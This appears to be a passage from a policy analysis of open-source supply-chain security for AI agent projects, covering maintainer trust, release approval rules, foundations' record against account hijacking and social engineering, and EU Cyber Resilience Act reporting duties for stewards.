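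People became OpenClaw maintainers by different routes. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Vincent Koc, now the foundation's chief architect, recalls that Steinberger ignored him, so he did security work to get noticed. Others built an integration or answered questions in voice chat. These are good reasons to trust someone, but a patient attacker could do the same things.

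OpenClaw displayed badges showing how many of a person's changes the project had merged. Koc says that some people copied other contributors' pull requests to raise this count, which was a quicker way to look trustworthy. Maintainers had to work out which version was the original. They now give more weight to test results, screenshots and records of the contributor's conversations with an AI agent. That evidence can show that a contributor understands a change, but a capable attacker would understand it too.

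OpenClaw's *Release policy* specifies who may publish more precisely than the announcement does. Write access to the repository does not include permission to approve a release. A person has to approve publication to npm, and the release system rejects any version without a verified signature. Known malware in a dependency blocks a release, but ordinary security warnings do not. One person may still be able to run and approve the same release, because the release checklist includes the approval command for whoever is running it if GitHub lists them as an approver.

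OpenClaw keeps its emergency procedures and rules for handling credentials in a private document. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but users can't tell whether the plan covers a hijacked maintainer account. A project could publish who has authority to halt releases without revealing how they do it.

### How foundations have fared against attacks

Foundations have succeeded most clearly against people who ask for power. When strangers emailed the OpenJS Foundation to demand a maintainer's role, the emails went to a council, which refused. Bachmeyer concluded from the emails that maintainers should be suspicious of anyone who claims a project has vulnerabilities but gives no details that would help fix them. Maintainers without a foundation can use this rule too.

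A foundation can also investigate after an incident. Following the University of Minnesota's experiment on Linux kernel reviewers, the Linux Foundation's advisory board determined what had happened to the flawed patches. A lone maintainer would have struggled to do this while also reviewing new patches.

Foundations have a weaker record against stolen accounts. In July 2018, an attacker took over the npm account of a maintainer of ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, and published malicious versions of two of its packages. The maintainer had reused a password and had not turned on two-factor login. ESLint belonged to the JS Foundation, which later became part of OpenJS, but this prevented neither lapse. The people who deceived the axios maintainer in 2026 also approached maintainers of Node.js, Express and Lodash, all OpenJS projects.

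Published accounts of the six agent-related hijackings of 2026 do not mention a foundation as the owner of any of the packages. This is weak evidence that foundations protect projects. Companies own most of the popular agent frameworks, so most victims would be company-owned even if foundations offered no protection. A foundation project whose own team controls publishing would also have been just as exposed to these attackers' methods.

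Speed is another problem. All six attacks were over within hours, while MCP's Core Maintainers and the Agentic AI Foundation's Technical Committee each meet every two weeks. Committees can decide in advance who may act alone in an emergency, but when one happens, the project needs someone available who has the right permissions.

The projects most at risk from long-term social engineering have also had trouble getting into foundations. Until recently, the Agentic AI Foundation admitted only projects with wide use and a diverse group of maintainers. In *Catch Them Early*, Surtani (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, announced a new entry stage for younger projects, called Sandbox, and wrote that a project with one maintainer and sudden popularity is in "the highest-risk position in open source".

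Sandbox projects get a neutral home and standard infrastructure, but no funding and no security scanning. They have 12 months to apply for the next stage, which requires six months of commits from at least two organisations. Otherwise the committee discusses whether to archive them. Surtani presents the foundation as a place where a lone maintainer can recruit help.

The deadline could also make maintainers less cautious. A maintainer who needs a contributor from a second organisation within a year has a reason to welcome whoever turns up, and an attacker could pose as that contributor. There is no sign that this has happened, and the stage is only a few months old. The foundation could reduce the risk by helping to find and check the newcomer, which a busy maintainer has little time to do.

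A small package with no prospect of joining a foundation may have to choose between a single owner and no owner. A foundation willing to hold an abandoned package, and to publish nothing until it found a maintainer, could have given event-stream's author an alternative to handing it to a stranger. Packages that depended on event-stream would have kept using the last clean version.

### Legal duties for stewards

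European law now gives foundations duties of their own. The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, according to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*. The act sets security rules for products that contain software. Most duties fall on manufacturers, meaning those who sell such products or release them under their own name as part of a business.

The Act has lighter rules for an "open-source software steward", an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that provides lasting support for open source software intended for commercial use. Foundations are the typical case. A person who maintains a package alone cannot be a steward, because only legal entities qualify. A company that sells its agent framework is a manufacturer and has heavier duties.

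| Date | What changed or will change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The European Commission published guidance on the Act |
| 11 September 2026 | Duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties begin |

These dates come from Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance includes 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts but is not binding, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. The *FAQ item index* from Sorena, a compliance company, applies the same two start dates to stewards, so their reporting duties are already in force and their other duties will follow in 2027.

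The Act's reporting requirement bears most directly on maintainer compromise. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe incident or a vulnerability that attackers are using. An incident is severe if it could put malicious code into a product, as a hijacked release could.

A steward has narrower reporting duties. It must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in developing the software, and severe incidents only if they affect systems it provides for development. An attacker who steals a token from a maintainer's laptop and uploads a malicious release straight to npm may never touch the foundation's systems. The foundation may then have nothing it must report, even if thousands of users have installed the malware.

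MCP has already built the Act into its rules. A maintainer who learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident must immediately tell a Core or Lead Maintainer on a dedicated channel, while working on the fix. The Core or Lead Maintainer then works with the Linux Foundation's steward, so a volunteer doesn't have to know which authority to contact or what the law requires.

Early reports could help when attackers move from one project to the next. The malicious LiteLLM releases came five days after the Trivy hijacking that led to them, so a report within 24 hours would have left four days for a warning. But the reports go to cybersecurity authorities, so other projects benefit only if the authorities or the affected project pass the information on quickly.

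From December 2027, stewards will also have to document a security policy that encourages secure development and proper vulnerability handling, and cooperate with the authorities that supervise products. The Act does not specify how a project should choose maintainers, how many people should approve a release or when old publishing rights should end. A foundation could cover all of this in its policy, beginning with a list of everyone who can publish each package. The Act exempts stewards from its fines, so foundations face little legal pressure to do so.
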